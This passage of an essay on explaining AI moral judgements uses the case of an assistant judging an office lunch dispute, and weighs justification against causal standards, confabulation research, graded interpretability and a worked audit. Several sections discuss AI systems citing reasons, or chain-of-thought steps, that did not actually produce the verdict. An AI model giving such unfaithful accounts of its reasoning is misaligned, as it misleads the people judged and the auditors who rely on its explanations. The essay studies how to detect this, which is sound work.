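The argument needn't resemble how the system reached its decision. Arnold and Scheutz wanted inspectors to see the norms behind a decision, whereas Benzmüller and Lomfeld would even accept reasons from a second opaque network, provided those reasons consistently met the norms.

Under this standard, Mara gets a reason she can dispute, and the governor can stop decisions that no norm supports. But when norms conflict, it may be too easy to find a justification. Suppose the assistant is harsher on people who make grammatical mistakes. It recommends a reprimand for Mara, and the governor finds the norm that people should check before taking food. Tom did the same thing, but the assistant recommends leniency for him, which the governor justifies with the norm that honest mistakes deserve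 leniency. Each explanation is acceptable alone, and neither mentions grammar. A reviewer could discover the problem only by comparing the two cases.

### People also give reasons after the fact

Benzmüller and Lomfeld defend their standard by comparing opaque AI systems with people, who often act on intuition and find reasons afterwards.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gathered much of the classic evidence for this in *Telling more than we can know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by guessing what would plausibly influence someone, rather than by observing what influenced those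 choices.

Jonathan Haidt extended the idea to morality in *The emotional dog and its rational tail* (2001). He argued that moral judgements usually start with a quick intuition, and that reasoning mostly comes later, to defend the judgement to other people. One of his examples is a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. People tend to call this wrong immediately and cite the risk of birth defects or emotional damage. When an interviewer reminds them that the story rules these out, many still call it wrong but say they can't explain why.

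These findings show that people can be wrong about their reasons, but not that they usually are. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer any of the stockings. But a manager who reprimands Mara after reading her message admitting she took the noodles probably knows the reason for the reprimand.

Zerilli and colleagues used evidence of this kind to argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument:

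1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.

According to Emma Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

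Hill rejects the second premise. He argues that the hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly stable and similar across people, while those of AI systems vary widely and change quickly. An AI system could therefore discriminate in new ways that nobody knows to look for, and still give reasons as plausible as a person's. The reversal in some models' apparent preferences when "Case 1" became "(A)" supports his point. Hill probably overstates how similar people are, but a manager's prejudices are at least of a familiar kind.

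Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. A model is much easier to test than a manager, which is a further reason for one. An investigator can give the model the same complaint a hundred times with one fact changed, but a manager would remember the first version. One model may also handle complaints in thousands of offices, so a single hidden fault can do far more damage. And if a manager can't explain a reprimand, that could just as well be a reason to expect more of managers.

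### Holding someone to a reason

A reason that someone thinks of only after making a decision can still affect what they do later. Suppose a manager tells Mara that honest mistakes don't deserve a reprimand. The manager may have thought of this reason only after deciding not to reprimand her. But if the manager reprimands Tom for an honest mistake the following week, the staff can call her inconsistent, and she will probably want to avoid that.

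Some experimental evidence suggests that this happens. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Most people didn't notice, and they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. When they later chose between the same two faces, they tended to pick the one they had defended. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues did something similar with political opinions. The changed opinions were still present a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for them.

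A language model's earlier reasons can also affect its later answers in a conversation, because they remain in the text it processes. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of eight models, found that attributing a moral position to a model affected whether the model accepted it. The more capable models kept their position when one voice agreed with them and two disagreed, and tended to yield only when all three disagreed. However, a model that favours a position because the position is supposedly its own may stick to a bad reason as firmly as a good one.

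*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) is less encouraging. The researchers led models into contradictions through conversation. The models defended their claims at first but later gave them up, although nobody had offered evidence that the claims were false. The researchers haven't tried this procedure on people, who might also give way.

The model's parameters stay the same between conversations, so what it tells Mara does not affect what it tells Tom unless someone stores the reason it gave her and supplies it again, or uses it in further training. Benzmüller and Lomfeld suggest training the opaque system on the reasons, so that its decisions gradually come to fit them. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that an AI system can be accountable if its commitments to the relevant norms are strong enough, and proposes conditions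 that researchers could test.

For now, it makes more sense for Mara to hold her employer to the assistant's reasons. The employer can write down the rule about honest mistakes, check later recommendations against it, and answer to staff when a recommendation breaks the rule.

### Naming what produced the verdict

A rule about future cases doesn't help Mara much if something else decided her case. The causal standard therefore requires an account to identify what produced the verdict.

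An example from Kidder, D'Cruz and Varshney's *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception* (2024) supports this standard. A lender approves or rejects each loan at random. An applicant with a bad record but a good excuse might get the loan, but only by luck, because her excuse played no causal role. Kidder and colleagues conclude that the lender hasn't respected her "right to be an exception", a term they take from Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan. The lender could still easily give a good justification for the loan afterwards.

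An account can meet the causal standard in more or less detail. It might identify only the facts that the verdict depended on, which experimenters can check by changing the story. It might also trace the steps from those facts to the verdict, which requires intervening inside the network. In most disputes the facts are enough. Mara, for example, wants to know whether her belief that the food was for everyone affected the verdict, and she can learn this without knowing which layer of the network retrieved that belief.

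The steps matter more when someone needs to predict how the system will treat unfamiliar cases. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about which of two patients should get a kidney. Some awarded points for each favourable attribute, while others ignored most attributes to simplify the choice. Half used thresholds or other non-linear rules, such as ignoring a difference in age until it is large enough. Two people could therefore choose the same patient and disagree about the next pair. Keswani and colleagues argue that matching people's decision process can be even more important for an AI system than matching their judgements. But people don't share one process, and four of the 20 changed their opinions during the interview.

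An explanation may correctly identify what caused the verdict, even if that cause was a bad reason, such as Mara's grammar. To defend the verdict, the employer would have to show that a good reason caused it.

### More depth for more powerful systems

Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, propose a graded standard. They arrange the options in a loose order, according to how hard it is to build a system that offers them:

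| Level | What people get | What this might mean for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | The verdict alone | "Reprimand" |
| Post-hoc explanation | Reasons from a second model | "She should have checked the lid" |
| Algorithmic transparency | A formal understanding of how the system learns, or proven limits on its behaviour | A guarantee that it never recommends dismissal for a first mistake |
| Decomposability | An intuitive explanation of each major step | What she believed, how careful she should have been, and how much blame follows |

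The required level rises with the system's autonomy, its capabilities, its effects on the world, and the range of its purposes and users. For example, someone who writes a program to put cheerful news first on her own screen may not need to explain its choices, but if she sells it to the public, it could help create echo chambers and deserves more scrutiny. Vijayaraghavan and Badea would require guarantees about the behaviour of a single-purpose system, and both guarantees and step-by-step explanations for a general-purpose one.

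Systems that can do more harm deserve more effort, but the number of users is a poor guide to how much harm a system can do. A program that ranks patients for one hospital's transplant list has few users, but a mistake could kill someone. Vijayaraghavan and Badea partly allow for this by treating every moral decision as potentially high-stakes.

A more serious difficulty is that chain of thought, which they present as a promising way to give users step-by-step explanations, can leave out what changed the answer, as the faithfulness experiments show. A system could therefore appear to reach the highest level while offering only a readable explanation written after the fact. The graded standard can help people decide how much detail to require, but someone still has to test whether the detail is true.

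### What the judged person can claim

*The Empathy Gap* (D'Cruz, Kidder and Varshney, 2022) takes the perspective of the person being judged. It discusses GH, a woman who wrote to a newspaper's advice column because her low credit score kept her from buying a home. She had missed three payments on a student overdraft while she was in an abusive and controlling relationship and had no money of her own. She began repaying the debt as soon as she had left and learned of the default.

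The credit score reflected the missed payments but not the reason for them. D'Cruz and colleagues use the case to distinguish forecasting what someone will do from judging whether she is trustworthy. A forecaster can use any fact that predicts repayment. If people in Tottenham repaid loans more reliably when the local football team was winning, a lender could use the team's results. A losing streak doesn't excuse a missed payment, but domination by an abuser does, even if it turns out not to predict repayment.

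A person can also do what others expect without deserving much credit. Suppose a friend promises to meet you at the airport. If he doesn't come because his partner needed emergency treatment, he is no less trustworthy for breaking his promise. If he comes only because a radio programme happened to remind him, he deserves less trust than keeping the promise would suggest.

D'Cruz and colleagues argue convincingly that a fair judgement of someone's trustworthiness must consider that person's reasons. They also claim that recognising excuses takes empathy, which current AI systems lack, so a human should be involved. They accept that empathy has its own biases, and that a formula using only age and missed court dates is better than almost all bail judges at predicting which defendants will flee.

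Language models weaken the claim about empathy because people can now explain their circumstances to them. Kidder and colleagues asked GPT-4, an old model, about a job applicant rejected for a gap in her employment, which she had spent caring for a dying parent. GPT-4 favoured reconsidering her. Kidder and colleagues still object that language models compare a person with patterns in other people's cases and don't imagine her point of view. But their example of the random lender shows only that the applicant's explanation has to affect the decision. A system might meet that condition without feeling anything. One reply can't show that GPT-4 met it, because the researchers didn't test a gap with a worse explanation.

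The public seems to want justifications from humans and machines alike. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments with about 200 Americans each. Participants read about real defendants and a decision to grant or deny bail. A human or an AI program advised the judge in one experiment and made the decision in the other. Participants then rated statements about several kinds of responsibility from −3 to 3.

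Participants agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify its advice or decision. Their rating was 0.167 points lower when the adviser was an AI program, but didn't differ significantly when the decision-maker was one. So when asked directly, people largely didn't apply the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues describe. The participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general. The researchers also didn't ask what a justification has to include, so participants might have been satisfied with a good reason that played no part in the decision.

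The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, leaves room for a similar disagreement. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Mara could reasonably read that as a right to know the actual basis of the verdict, but the phrase doesn't specify how detailed the information must be.

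### An audit of the verdict on Mara

Now suppose the assistant reads the complaint and a week of office messages, then recommends only that Mara replace the lunch, with no reprimand.

An auditor can usefully follow the order of questions in a theory of blame by Bertram Malle and colleagues, which Lima and colleagues summarise. Did Mara cause the harm? Did she do it intentionally? If so, what were her reasons? If not, should she have prevented it, and could she have? Nobody disputes that she ate the noodles, so the audit concentrates on what she knew and how careful she should have been.

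| Question | The assistant's answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What did Mara believe? | That the noodles were left over from the meeting | Ask Mara, and ask the assistant other questions that depend on the same belief |
| What is the evidence? | An email inviting staff to eat the leftovers | See whether Mara received it, then remove it and ask for a new verdict |
| What would reverse the verdict? | Proof that she had read the name on the lid | Add such proof and ask again |
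| Whose perspective is missing? | Mara's, because nobody asked her | Get her account, add it and ask again |

The auditor finds that the email is real but went to a list that didn't include Mara. She also finds that, after lunch, Mara had thanked "whoever left out those noodles" in the office chat. The assistant hadn't mentioned this message. The auditor then runs several versions of the file 100 times each, with these invented results:

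| Version of the file | Recommendations without a reprimand |
|---|---|
| Original | 90 |
| Email removed | 88 |
| Chat message removed | 35 |
| Both removed | 33 |
| Original, plus a message in which Mara mentions the name on the lid | 6 |

The verdict depended heavily on the chat message and hardly at all on the email. The message is decent evidence of an honest mistake, because someone who knowingly took a colleague's lunch probably wouldn't announce it. The assistant had a reasonable basis for its verdict but cited a bad one. Replacing the email with the chat message in its explanation would be enough to meet the justification standard, but the causal standard requires tests like these to establish that the new explanation is true.

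The results don't quite show that the assistant attributed a belief to Mara. It may just be lenient towards people who write friendly messages. The auditor can test this by replacing the message with an equally friendly one about the weather. She can also ask the assistant whether the complaint would have surprised Mara, to see whether its answer relies on the same belief.

Mara then tells the auditor that the receptionist had said everything on the top shelf came from the meeting, which makes her look less careless. D'Cruz and colleagues suggest asking whether it was reasonable to expect the person to act differently, and what prevented them from doing so. The auditor can add the receptionist's remark to the file and check whether the assistant now expects less of Mara. The colleague might also explain that he labelled the box because someone had taken his lunch before.

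Repeated runs cannot settle whether a person who has heard that food is shared should still read the lid. The assistant should state in its account how much care it expected of Mara, so that she and her colleague can argue about that expectation.

### Readable accounts and complete ones

A complete account of the computation would be useless to Mara. A model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 70 billion multiplications to produce each token, and reading them at one per second would take her more than 2,000 years.

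Any explanation a person can read must leave out almost everything, and the omissions can mislead the reader. Vijayaraghavan and Badea call oversimplification the fundamental limitation of step-by-step explanations. "She thought the noodles were for everyone" could truthfully explain why the assistant excused Mara, but it leaves out that the assistant would have expected more care from a manager. If Mara's manager relied on that explanation, he might wrongly expect the same leniency.

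Researchers could test a short account by seeing whether it helps people predict the system's verdicts. They could show it to one group and not to another, then ask both groups how the assistant would judge 20 new complaints. If the account doesn't improve people's predictions, it probably leaves out something important. If it does, the employer could give Mara the short version and keep the evidence and test results for anyone who wants to challenge it.

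A misleading account can still pass this test. Suppose the assistant is more lenient towards older employees but cites length of service in its explanations. Older employees have usually worked there longer, so readers would predict most verdicts correctly. To find the error, researchers would need to include cases such as a 55-year-old in her first week.
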